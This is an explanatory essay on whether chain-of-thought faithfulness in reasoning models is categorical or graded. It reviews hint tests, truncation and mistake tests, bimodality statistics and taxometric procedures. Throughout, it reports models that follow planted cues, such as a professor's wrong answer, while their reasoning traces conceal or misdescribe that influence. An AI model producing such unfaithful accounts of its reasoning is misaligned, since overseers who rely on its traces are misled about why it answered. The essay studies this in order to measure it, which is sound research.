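# Is Reasoning Faithfulness in Language Models a Matter of Kinds or of Degree?

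## What is reasoning faithfulness, and what would it mean for it to come in kinds?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models often do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps first, and developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length without being asked. The text a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. The chain of thought from a single attempt at a question is called a reasoning trace.

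People read these traces to find out why a model answered as it did. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way of interpreting the model. This assumes that the trace reflects what actually produced the answer. A trace is faithful to the extent that it does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a human reader. A trace can be fluent and correct in every line and still have nothing to do with how the model produced its answer.

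Researchers usually define faithfulness as a matter of degree. The textbook-style treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the "degree" to which the stated reasoning is causally responsible for the output. Yet much of the discussion divides reasoning into types. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) distinguish two modes, chain of thought as computation and chain of thought as rationalisation, and call the second "decorative". These two descriptions cannot be equally apt, since either there are two kinds of reasoning trace or "faithful" and "unfaithful" name the ends of a scale.

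### The hint test

Suppose a model answers a four-option chemistry question with C. An experimenter then asks the same question but adds that a chemistry professor believes the answer is B. B is wrong, but the model now picks it. In its reasoning trace, the model might write that the professor's opinion decides a close call, or it might work through some bond energies and arrive at B without mentioning the professor. The addition changed the answer in both cases, but a reader could discover this only from the first trace.

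This is a hint test: the experimenter plants a cue to a wrong answer in the prompt and checks whether a model that follows the cue says so. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran one on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 498 multiple-choice questions and six sorts of hint, a Stanford professor's opinion among them. Each model first answered every question without a hint, which gave a baseline. It then answered with the hint in place. Young counted the hint as an influence only if the second answer differed from the baseline and also matched the option in the hint. The faithfulness rate is then a simple proportion:

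faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Across the five text-based hints, 10,276 answers met both conditions. A language model acting as judge found an acknowledgement in 7,161 of the traces, or 69.7 per cent.

The test counts only cases where the professor's opinion visibly changed the model's answer. It excludes a model that ignores the professor, which has nothing to disclose, and one that had already chosen B and only became more confident after the prompt said a professor agreed. Because the test covers only this one planted influence, a trace that passes may still misdescribe everything else that went into the answer.

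### Acknowledgement and dependence

Hint tests are acknowledgement measures, meaning measures of whether the trace mentions or credits a known influence. This approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). As Barez and colleagues recount, they arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position, and found that models followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their explanations. Chen and colleagues (2025) applied hint tests to reasoning models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had followed about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Crediting a hint requires more than mentioning it. Young asked the judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer, which is a stricter test than whether the word "professor" appears in the text.

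A dependence measure tests whether altering the text of a reasoning trace changes the model's answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) began this family of measures in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting traces short and inserting mistakes into them. In the truncation test, they cut a trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, asking the model for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as it does after all five, the other four did little to produce it. In the mistake test, they replaced one sentence with a faulty version, let the model continue, and compared the new answer with the original. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that these interventions can address different questions. Removing text shows whether the model needs its reasoning, whereas inserting an error shows whether incorrect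 reasoning constrains what comes next.

The two families correspond fairly well to two conditions that Barez and colleagues place on a faithful chain of thought. One is causal relevance. If an assertion could be reversed without changing the answer, it was not part of the justification. The other is completeness, which requires the text to include all the relevant causes. Dependence measures bear on relevance and acknowledgement measures on completeness, and a trace can meet one condition without the other. If the trace in which the model openly defers to the professor were deleted, the model may well still answer B, because the prompt still mentions the professor. The trace with the bond energies might really have led the model to B step by step while omitting what first steered it toward that answer.

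So neither family of measures tests faithfulness directly. Lanham and colleagues define post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that a model generates after the conclusion is already settled. They note that such reasoning might still be faithful, and that reasoning that does drive the answer might not be. They claim only that there are fewer ways for reasoning to be unfaithful when the answer depends on it. Whether the measures agree well enough to serve as signs of a single property is a separate problem.

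### Tall people and two species

Experimenters cannot observe faithfulness directly. They score signs of it, such as whether a model mentions a hint or keeps its answer when a sentence is removed from its reasoning, and infer faithfulness from several scores together. Each score is an indicator, and the unobserved property is a latent variable. Both terms come from psychology, where researchers infer anxiety and psychopathy in the same way.

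Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, contrasts two structures that a latent variable can have. Cases may lie on a continuum, where they differ only in amount, or a real boundary may divide them into two groups. The higher-scoring group is then called a taxon, and the other group is its complement. Members of a taxon can still vary, so if faithful traces formed a taxon, some could be more faithful than others.

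Height is a standard example of a continuum. A club for tall people has to pick an entry height, and if it moves the cutoff from 185 to 183 centimetres, only the membership list changes. The willow warbler and the chiffchaff, by contrast, are separate species, though they are so similar that people tell them apart most easily by song. Their measurements overlap, so any rule based on wing length will misclassify some birds. These are real errors because the two species were distinct before anyone measured them. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who founded this line of work, held that whether a case is like height or like the two species is an empirical question, "not a matter of convention or preference" (Meehl 1995, *Bootstraps taxometrics*).

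The existence of a label therefore doesn't show whether it marks a distinct kind or a range on a continuum. Ruscio remarks that a clinic or a court can classify people as psychopaths whatever the latent structure of psychopathy turns out to be. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) make much the same point about developmental diagnoses. If the underlying traits are continuous, the diagnoses may still be useful for deciding who gets support, but they are not evidence of a natural break.

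Some faithfulness research also relies on cut-offs along a continuous scale. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and looked for models that reasoned to the same answer both times. They flagged a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points on that group of questions, and the correct answer to the version with lower accuracy went against that lean. They then varied the first cut-off from 30 to 70 points and the second from 3 to 10. The ranking of the models held throughout, which is good reason to trust it, but this does not show a gap in the data at 50 points, and they do not claim one. They also warn readers not to treat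 the patterns of unfaithfulness they describe as a formal taxonomy, since one pair can show several at once.

The natural candidate for a boundary between kinds of faithfulness is a difference in how the model reaches its answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes this difference with two causal structures. In a causal chain, the instruction leads to the chain of thought, which leads to the answer. In a common-cause structure, the instruction produces both, and the chain of thought explains the answer after the fact. If every chain of thought came from one structure or the other, with little in between, faithfulness would come in kinds, and its various indicators would correlate because they would all depend on which structure was present.

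The same paper gives a reason to doubt that faithfulness comes in kinds. A language model produces each word from everything before it, including both the question and the reasoning, so it can always reach the answer from either one, and the paper concludes that real behaviour is most likely "a mixture of reasoning and explaining". This is a serious but not decisive reason to favour a continuum, because "mixture" could describe two situations. Every trace might blend the two processes in some proportion, which would make a continuum, or some traces might be nearly all reasoning and the rest nearly all explaining, which would make kinds.

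Jacovi and Goldberg urged the field to replace the binary notion of faithfulness with a graded one for a different reason. They argued that an explanation only approximates the process it explains, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ, and a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn". This argument counts against a class of perfectly faithful explanations, but imperfect explanations could still fall into two separate groups, just as willow warblers form a species even though none is a perfect specimen.

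A taxon also does not need a perfectly sharp boundary. Haslam (2009), in *The taxon concept is not taxonic*, argued that if taxa can have intermediate members, the distinction between taxonic and nontaxonic variables is no longer all-or-nothing, but a finding that something is taxonic is still not arbitrary. A reasoning trace would be an intermediate case if the model worked out half the problem in it and rationalised the other half. Faithfulness could still come in kinds if there were a few such traces, but not if there were a great many.

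Whether faithfulness comes in kinds or degrees affects where we set a threshold for trusting a trace and how we interpret a model's score. If faithful and unfaithful traces form separate groups, we can set the threshold at the boundary between them, and the score is the share of the model's traces in the unfaithful group. If faithfulness is only a matter of degree, we have to base the threshold on something else, such as the harm from trusting a bad trace, and the score is the average amount by which all the model's traces fall short.

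### Steps, traces, tasks and models

The question also requires specifying what counts as a case, meaning the thing being sorted or placed on a scale. A case could be a single step, a whole trace, a task or a model, and researchers have worked with all four. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) has a language model assign each trace a code of 0, 1 or 2, with 0 for unfaithful, so its three groups follow from the coding scheme. Lanham and colleagues compared tasks. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time, against less than 10 per cent on three sets of mostly school-level science questions. Young compared models, whose acknowledgement rates ran from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

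Results for one sort of case do not carry over to another. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) scores unfaithfulness as a quantity for both final answers and individual steps, and relates it to the model's uncertainty. More unfaithful answers tended to be more uncertain, but the association weakened markedly for steps further back from the answer and sometimes reversed.

Faithfulness can also come in kinds at one level and vary by degree at another. Suppose every trace is either wholly used or wholly ignored, and ten models use 5, 15, 25 per cent of their traces, and so on up to 95. The traces come in two kinds, while the models form a continuum. Now suppose instead that traces range smoothly from ignored to used within each model, but one training method raises the whole range. The models may then fall into two types even though no single model's traces do. A spread of rates like Young's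 therefore doesn't show whether traces differ in kind or by degree, because the judge gave each trace a yes or a no, and the proportion of yeses can fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent in either case.

Statistical methods exist for telling kinds from continua. Taxometric analysis, which Meehl and colleagues developed, tests for the pattern that a hidden boundary would leave in the relations between indicators, and latent-class analysis fits a model in which the data come from several unobserved groups. Both methods need several indicators for each case. Young has released the model outputs and the verdict on every trace, but the verdicts all concern acknowledgement, and nobody altered those traces to see whether the answers would change. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that applies either method to reasoning faithfulness, though they would have missed work published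 only elsewhere. For now the evidence has to come from experiments designed for other purposes, mostly to estimate how often models are unfaithful or to test whether they use their reasoning at all.

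## Why can a histogram of scores not settle the question?

Counting the peaks in a histogram of trace scores from such experiments is not a reliable way to tell whether the traces fall into distinct kinds or along a continuum. Two distinct groups often produce a single peak, and a single population can produce two.

### Two groups, one peak

Textbooks often use the heights of men and women, plotted together, as an example of a distribution with two peaks. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, checked this against survey data on Americans in their twenties. Men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 2.92 and 2.75 inches. When they combined two normal distributions (bell curves) with these averages and standard deviations in equal parts, the result had one peak.

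The general rule, which they trace back to 1904, is that an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. Their proof uses the shape of the normal curve, which bends like a dome within one standard deviation of its mean and like a bowl beyond that. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them is in the bowl-shaped part of both curves, so their sum dips there. If the means are closer, the halfway point is in the dome-shaped part of both, and the sum peaks there.

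In an invented example, half the traces in a set are faithful and half are not, and a dependence measure scores each from 0 to 100. The faithful traces average 55 and the others 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. Out of 1,000 traces, about 26 will score within half a point of 40, about 26 within half a point of 55, and about 30 within half a point of 47.5. The histogram therefore has only one peak, midway between the two averages. Even the best cut-off, 47.5, puts 23 per cent of the traces in the wrong group.

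Groups of unequal size usually have to be further apart than equal groups to produce two peaks. By Schilling and colleagues' figures, a 60–40 split needs a separation of 2.44 standard deviations, and a 70–30 split, which is roughly how Young's judge divided the traces, needs 2.72. The dip between the peaks is also shallow when it first appears. In an equal mixture, the middle falls 36 per cent below the peaks only when the groups are about three standard deviations apart.

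### One population, two peaks

Some spurious peaks in histograms are noise. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, and the line has two clear peaks although all the students were men. They also cite a researcher who drew 12 samples of 50 from a single normal distribution and found that about eight of the histograms were irregular enough to pass for two-peaked. Larger samples solve this problem, but they do not help when the second peak comes from the scale.

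Suppose that each prompt in a hint test has its own probability, *p*, that the model will acknowledge the hint. Statisticians often convert probabilities into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

In log-odds, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a bell curve suits them better than it suits probabilities, which stop at 0 and 1.

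Now let the log-odds of all the prompts follow one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. There is a single population with a single peak. Converting back to probabilities squeezes the tails, since every prompt with log-odds above 2.2 has to fit between 0.9 and 1. The density of *p* is then

f(*p*) = [1 ÷ (σ√(2π))] × [1 ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*))] × exp(−(log-odds)² ÷ 2σ²)

The exponential term is the original bell curve, which concentrates prompts in the middle. The term 1 ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)) comes from the squeezing and piles them up at the ends. If *x* is the log-odds, then near the middle the bell curve lowers the log of the density by *x*²/(2σ²), while the squeezing raises it by about *x*²/4. When σ² is greater than 2, the squeezing has the larger effect, and the histogram of probabilities has a peak towards each end.

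With a standard deviation of 3, about 46 per cent of prompts have a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. Only 11 per cent fall between 0.4 and 0.6, a range as wide as the two end ranges together. The population that generated this histogram has no boundary anywhere in it, even though the histogram looks as if the model acknowledges hints on one kind of prompt and not on another.

The conversion kept the prompts in the same order and changed only the spacing between their scores. The number of peaks therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, whereas membership of a real group does not. In the extreme case, replacing every score with its percentile rank flattens any histogram, even one of measurements from a mixed flock of two species, such as willow warblers and chiffchaffs.

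### Peaks that come from the scoring

Researchers rarely know how likely each prompt is to produce an acknowledgement. If they sample one trace per prompt and ask a judge for a yes or a no, as Young did, every prompt scores either 0 or 1. A histogram with 70 per cent of the scores at 1 could arise because every prompt has a 70 per cent chance of producing an acknowledgement, or because 70 per cent of prompts always produce one and the rest never do.

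Repeated sampling can distinguish prompts that sometimes lead a model to acknowledge a hint from prompts that always or never do. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) generated 128 traces per example and calculated how often at least one of *k* traces acknowledged the hint. If every prompt had a 30 per cent chance of producing an acknowledgement, that figure would exceed 99 per cent with 16 traces. If 30 per cent of prompts always produced one and the rest never did, it would stay at 30 per cent for any number of traces. The figure climbed steadily for some types of hint, which rules out a split into "always" and "never" for those hints. It barely moved for two others, a pattern of black squares and a hint placed in metadata. A flat line fits two separate groups of prompts, but it also fits a continuum on which most prompts have a probability close to 0 or 1.

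A pass-or-fail score can also create a jump where the underlying property changes smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, in which a binary benchmark reports only the probability that a continuous score *Z* is greater than a threshold τ. This probability can rise sharply as *Z* gradually passes τ. Acknowledgement is similar, since a trace can leave out the professor, mention the professor in passing, treat the opinion as a reason to recheck the work, or show the model deferring to it outright. A judge who has to answer yes or no must draw a line somewhere in that range, so two traces that differ by a few words can get opposite answers.

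Scores also crowd together when a test is too easy or too hard, because they cannot go above the maximum or below the minimum (ceiling and floor effects). Young scored the same traces with the language-model judge and with a separate two-stage pipeline. For nine of the 12 models, the judge's acknowledgement rates run from 60.9 to 89.9 per cent, with no gap between neighbours larger than 6 points. Under the pipeline, six of those nine models score between 91 and 99 per cent and the other three between 67 and 75, with a gap of 16 points between the groups. Someone who saw only the pipeline's figures might conclude that there were two types of model. Crowding near the ceiling explains only part of the difference, because the two methods also rank the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh of the nine under the judge and first under the pipeline.

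### The dispute over emergent abilities

Machine-learning researchers have already argued at length about whether sudden jumps in scores are real. The debate was about "emergent abilities", where small models score close to chance on a task and larger ones suddenly do well. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

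A five-digit answer to an addition problem counts as correct only if all five digits are right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. The average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, so the improvement looks like a breakthrough only when measured by the share of correct answers.

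Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they rescored the outputs of GPT-3 models on arithmetic. Accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size, but a measure of how many digits were wrong improved smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, they found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one for picking the right option and one for matching a target string exactly. Small test sets made the jumps look sharper, because a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions. When they generated more test data, even the smallest models scored above chance.

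Later work has found jumps that survive a change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability models gave the correct option. Performance still rose sharply once the models' training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain point. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. In one experiment, they partly reset a small model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture that included exam questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid answer, while others reached at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The two clusters remained when a continuous measure of error replaced accuracy. In other runs, clusters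 appeared only under the continuous measure, so pass-or-fail scoring can hide groups as well as create them.

The peaks are easiest to explain in another of their experiments, where Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. They then tested the models on sentences where the correct rule would score 100 per cent and the shortcut 0. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, while three-layer models formed a single peak around 70. The two peaks are good evidence of kinds because there is an independent account of what each group of models has learned. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, ask for the same sort of evidence in the wider dispute over emergence. They consider an abrupt curve neither necessary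 nor sufficient, and are convinced by cases where researchers can identify an internal mechanism behind the ability.

When faithfulness scores form two peaks, the first precaution is to repeat the measurement with a graded score. For example, an experimenter who removes a reasoning step can record how far the probability of the original answer falls, as well as whether the answer changes.

### The dip test

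Researchers can at least use a formal test for more than one peak instead of judging by eye. The usual choice is the dip test, from *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985). It starts with a curve showing the share of cases at or below each score. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the curve of that shape that best fits the data's curve, and the "dip" is the largest vertical gap between the two curves.

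To decide whether a dip is too large to be chance, researchers compare it with the dips in samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which all scores are equally likely. In large samples, the uniform distribution is the one-peaked distribution hardest to tell from a two-peaked one, so the test is conservative.

That caution means the test can miss real groups. Maechler's documentation for a widely used version of the test, *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, gives an example with two groups of 50 whose means are three standard deviations apart, in which the result is usually not significant. Thrun, Gehlert and Ultsch (2020), in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, gradually moved two groups of 15,500 apart. There are two peaks once the separation exceeds 2 standard deviations, but the test did not reliably detect the second until the separation reached about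 2.4.

Yes-or-no data cause the opposite problem. In Maechler's first example, the data are two zeros and two ones, and the test rejects a single peak with a *p*-value of 0. It would do the same for Young's verdicts, purely because the judge had only two possible answers.

An older alternative, the bimodality coefficient, is less reliable for lopsided distributions. In large samples it equals (skewness² + 1) ÷ kurtosis, where skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and kurtosis how heavy its tails are. Values above 0.555, the figure for a uniform distribution, supposedly indicate two peaks. But skewness also raises the coefficient, and *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of a lopsided distribution with one obvious peak that scores higher than another with two. The coefficient is therefore a poor tool for scores of individual reasoning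 steps, which tend to be heavily skewed.

If the dip test rejects a single peak, that shows that this score has more than one peak on this scale and for this selection of cases, but it does not establish that there are distinct kinds. With enough prompts, the test would also reject a single peak in the log-odds example. It could also do so if the experimenter had left out the middle of a continuum, for instance by pooling tasks on which models nearly always use their reasoning with tasks on which they almost never do. A failure to reject a single peak does not establish a continuum either, since two groups 1.5 standard deviations apart form only one peak.

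### Why one score is not enough

Clustering algorithms, which sort cases into groups by similarity, do not solve the problem. As Toffalini and colleagues point out, these algorithms divide the data into groups without testing whether the groups exist, and the common ones find too many groups in simulations with realistic data.

A researcher can explain almost any single histogram either as overlapping groups or as one population on a suitably stretched scale. Using several indicators helps because the two explanations predict different relationships among them. *Dimensional psychotic experiences in adolescence*, a taxometric study, explains that if there are two groups, the covariance between two indicators should peak at some point along a third, and if there is a continuum, it should not. The groups need not be far enough apart to see in a histogram. *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating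 Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity* gives the usual requirement as a separation of at least 1.25 standard deviations on each indicator. At that distance, two equal, normally distributed groups still form a single peak.

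## How does the taxometric method test for kinds?

Meehl developed taxometric analysis to test his conjecture that people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a separate group, the schizotypy taxon. From the 1960s he and his colleagues set out their procedures in a series of technical reports (Ruscio and Wang, 2022). Because the procedures examine only how indicators relate to one another, a researcher can use them without knowing which cases belong to which group.

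Suppose 1,000 reasoning traces each have three scores, one from truncating the trace, one from inserting mistakes, and one for how fully the trace credits a hint. Half the traces are faithful, and they average 2 points higher on every score. Within each group, each score has a standard deviation of 1 point and the scores are unrelated. Across the whole set, any two scores still correlate at 0.5 because faithful traces tend to be higher on both.

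A second invented set has the same correlations and the same overall spread but no groups. Faithfulness in this set follows a single bell curve. The two sets would have identical correlation tables, but the taxometric procedures produce different curves for them.

### MAMBAC: moving a cut along one score

MAMBAC stands for "mean above minus below a cut" and needs two indicators. The researcher sorts the cases by one indicator (the input), makes a cut near the bottom, and subtracts the average of the other indicator (the output) below the cut from its average above the cut. The researcher then moves the cut up a little and repeats the calculation. Ruscio and Wang's software makes 50 cuts by default, with the first and last cuts each 25 cases from an end.

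In the set with two groups, each result depends on how well the cut separates them:

difference in output = (faithful share above the cut − faithful share below it) × 2

At the lowest cut, nearly all of the 25 traces below are unfaithful and about half of the 975 above are faithful, so the difference is about 1.0. At a middle cut, 84 per cent of the traces above are faithful, compared with 16 per cent of those below, and the difference rises to about 1.4. It falls back to 1.0 at the highest cut, which gives the curve a hump.

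In the set without groups, the difference is about 1.7 at either end and only 1.1 in the middle, so the curve dips in the middle. The 25 traces with the lowest input scores are there partly because they are very unfaithful, so their output scores are very low too. In the set with groups, the lowest 25 are unfaithful traces that happened to score badly on the input, and their output scores are no worse than those of other unfaithful traces.

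Three indicators give six pairings of input and output, and researchers usually average the six curves.

### MAXCOV and MAXEIG: looking for a peak in the covariance

MAXCOV, short for "maximum covariance", needs three indicators. The researcher sorts the cases by one indicator, divides them into slices, and calculates the covariance between the other two within each slice.

Ruscio illustrates this with height, voice pitch and nonverbal sensitivity in a sample of equal numbers of men and women. Pitch and sensitivity are unrelated among women and among men, so they show little correlation in the shortest tenth of the sample, which is nearly all women, or in the tallest tenth, which is nearly all men. In the middle, where men and women are mixed, the two measures are positively correlated because women tend to score higher on both.

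The size of the peak follows from a formula that Hidegkuti and De Boeck, in *A comparison of two approaches to investigate the categorical vs. dimensional nature*, set out under its usual name, the general covariance mixture theorem. If a proportion *P* of the cases in a slice belong to the taxon, then

covariance = *P* × (covariance within the taxon) + (1 − *P*) × (covariance within the complement) + *P*(1 − *P*) × *D*₁ × *D*₂

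where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the differences between the two groups' averages on the two output indicators. The last term comes from group membership itself. Score membership as 1 for the taxon and 0 for the complement, and its variance is *P*(1 − *P*). Moving from 0 to 1 raises the first output by *D*₁ and the second by *D*₂, so membership makes them rise and fall together.

If the indicators are unrelated within groups, the first two terms are zero. In the invented example both differences are 2, so the covariance is 4 × *P*(1 − *P*). This equals 1.0 in a slice where half the traces are faithful, 0.36 where 10 per cent are, and 0.08 where 2 per cent are. In the set without groups, the covariance is about 0.5 in every narrow slice, so the curve is flat.

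Indicators are usually somewhat related within each group. If that relation is similar in both groups, the first two terms add a similar amount to every slice. This raises the whole curve, including its ends, but the peak stays at the same slice.

The peak moves when the groups are unequal in size. Ruscio points out that in a sample with 10 per cent men, the middle tenth by height is still mostly women, and the most even mixture may not come until the ninth or tenth slice. The curve then climbs to its right-hand end without falling. A continuum with skewed indicators can produce the same shape, because scores are more spread out in the higher slices and the covariance grows with the spread. For decades this ambiguity was one of the method's worst problems, since rare disorders and skewed questionnaires are both common in clinical research.

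MAXEIG ("maximum eigenvalue") extends MAXCOV to more than two output indicators. It replaces the single covariance with the largest eigenvalue of the table of covariances, which summarises how strongly the outputs vary together. It also replaces separate slices with overlapping windows, each typically sharing 90 per cent of its cases with the next. The two procedures are so similar that agreement between them is no extra evidence. Ruscio, Carney and colleagues (2017), in *Using the Comparison Curve Fix Index (CCFI) in Taxometric Analyses*, report a correlation of 0.999 between the two procedures' results on 100,000 simulated samples.

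### L-Mode: combining the scores

L-Mode ("latent mode") comes closest to counting peaks in a histogram. The researcher uses factor analysis to find the weighted combination of indicators that best captures what they have in common, then plots the distribution of the cases' scores on that combination. The plot should have two peaks if the cases form two groups and one peak if they lie on a continuum.

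This can succeed where a histogram of one indicator fails because combining indicators averages out their noise. Suppose two equal groups differ by 1.25 standard deviations on each of four indicators. Two peaks appear only when the separation exceeds 2, so a histogram of any one indicator has a single peak. If the indicators are unrelated within groups, averaging all four cuts the standard deviation within each group in half and leaves the difference between the groups unchanged, so the separation doubles to 2.5 and a second peak appears. If the indicators correlate at 0.3 within groups, averaging removes less of the noise, and the separation reaches only 1.8, which is too small for two peaks.

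### Simulated comparison data

Researchers originally judged all these curves by eye, comparing them with textbook curves that Meehl and a colleague had produced from normally distributed artificial data. Real data often aren't normally distributed, so a curve rising to its right-hand end could reflect either a small taxon or skew. Researchers had to guess which, and those hoping to find a taxon could easily see one. A curve without a peak was also ambiguous, since it might mean a continuum or poor indicators.

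In 2007 Ruscio and two colleagues introduced a better standard of comparison. Their method generates two artificial populations for each study, both with the same number of indicators as the real data, the same distribution of scores on each indicator and the same correlations. One population is a continuum. To make the other, the method provisionally divides the real cases into two groups, reproduces the features of each group separately, and merges the results. It then draws samples of the same size as the real one from both populations and analyzes them with the same procedures as the real data. A skewed indicator is equally skewed in all three sets of data, so skew alone is no longer mistaken for a taxon. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, a study of German adolescents, illustrates what is now normal practice. It uses MAMBAC,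 MAXEIG and L-Mode, with 100,000 simulated cases in each population and 100 samples from each.

The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) measures which simulated curve the real one resembles more. At each point on the real curve, the researcher takes the vertical gap to the curve from the simulated continuum, squares it, averages the squares over all points and takes the square root. This is the misfit to continuous data. The misfit to categorical data uses the gaps to the other curve. Then

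CCFI = misfit to continuous data ÷ (misfit to continuous data + misfit to categorical data)

If the misfit is 0.06 for the continuum and 0.02 for the two groups, the CCFI is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75, which favours two groups. A CCFI of 0 means the data match the continuum perfectly, 1 means they match the groups perfectly, and 0.5 means both fit equally well. Researchers commonly treat values from 0.45 to 0.55 as ambiguous, though some use a wider range of 0.40 to 0.60. Unlike a missing peak, a low CCFI is positive evidence for a continuum.

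Meehl insisted on consistency testing, meaning that nobody should infer a taxon from a single procedure. For a long time researchers chose their own checks. One rule of thumb was to accept a taxon if the various curves gave similar estimates of its base rate, with a standard deviation below 0.1. When Hidegkuti and De Boeck applied this rule to MAXCOV results on simulated data, it indicated a continuum every time, whether or not the data contained groups. The current recommendation is to average the CCFI over several distinct procedures. Ruscio and colleagues report that this average fell on the correct side of 0.5 in 98.0 per cent of the 100,000 simulated samples, half of which contained groups. Accuracy was 99.4 per cent when the 5.2 per cent of results that were ambiguous were set aside.

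These figures come from favourable conditions. Every sample had either two groups or none, and the same algorithm simulated both the samples and the comparison data. Real data can differ from both structures in ways the simulations don't reproduce.

### CCFI profiles

To simulate two groups, a researcher must choose their sizes, but the base rate is usually unknown. The researcher therefore repeats the analysis for 39 assumed base rates, from 0.025 to 0.975 in steps of 0.025, and plots the CCFI for each to make a CCFI profile. If there is a taxon, the profile should peak near its true base rate. In an early demonstration, the profile peaked at an assumed base rate of 0.40, where the CCFI was 0.687, and the true base rate was 0.416. Across 50,000 simulated samples with groups, the base rate estimated from the averaged profile was typically off by less than 2 percentage points.

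The whole profile also identifies structure slightly more accurately than a single CCFI. Ruscio and colleagues averaged the 39 values, giving more weight to those near the estimated base rate, and classified 98.2 per cent of samples correctly. The choice of base rate made little difference, because picking one of the 39 values at random still gave 97.0 per cent when they averaged the three procedures.

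The procedures often agree. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* reports profile values of 0.320 for MAXEIG, 0.355 for MAMBAC and 0.289 for L-Mode in its full sample, all well inside the range that favours a continuum.

### What data the method needs

Ruscio and Wang recommend at least 300 cases, with at least 50 of them, and at least 10 per cent, in the suspected taxon. MAMBAC can run on two indicators, while MAXEIG and L-Mode need three. Each indicator should have at least four ordered values. In MAXCOV, for example, sorting cases by a yes-or-no score would produce only two slices, too few to show a peak with a slope on each side.

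The usual minimum separation between groups is 1.25 standard deviations on every indicator, and the covariance formula helps to explain why. A difference of 2 on both outputs gives a peak covariance of 1.0, but a difference of 1.25 gives only 0.39, which is easier to lose in sampling error. Within each group, indicators should correlate at no more than about 0.30. Three scores that are nearly copies of one another would fail this test because they would rise and fall together whether or not there was a boundary.

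To check the last two conditions, a researcher must assign cases to provisional groups before knowing whether any groups exist. The researcher can use a diagnosis or an accepted cut-off or, if neither is available, place some proportion of the highest scorers in the taxon. The thresholds are not absolute, since simulations suggest that data strong in one respect can make up for a shortfall in another. Published studies do fall short of them. In the study of callous-unemotional traits, the provisional taxon in the full sample contained 313 adolescents but only 8.1 per cent of the total, and the average separation on one set of indicators was 1.16 standard deviations.

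### What psychologists have found with it

Studies using the method have mostly found continua. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, gathered 317 findings from 183 articles that had used the CCFI. Of these, 240 favoured a continuum, 53 favoured a taxon and 24 were ambiguous. The paper gives the ratio of continuum to taxon findings as five to one. The average CCFI was 0.40. They sorted the findings into 17 areas, including mood disorders, personality and sexuality, and no area as a whole clearly favoured taxa.

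Independent studies found biological sex to be a taxon, which is reassuring about the method. Six psychological variables were also candidates, including problem gambling, autism and alcohol use disorder, though the evidence for most of them came from a single replication.

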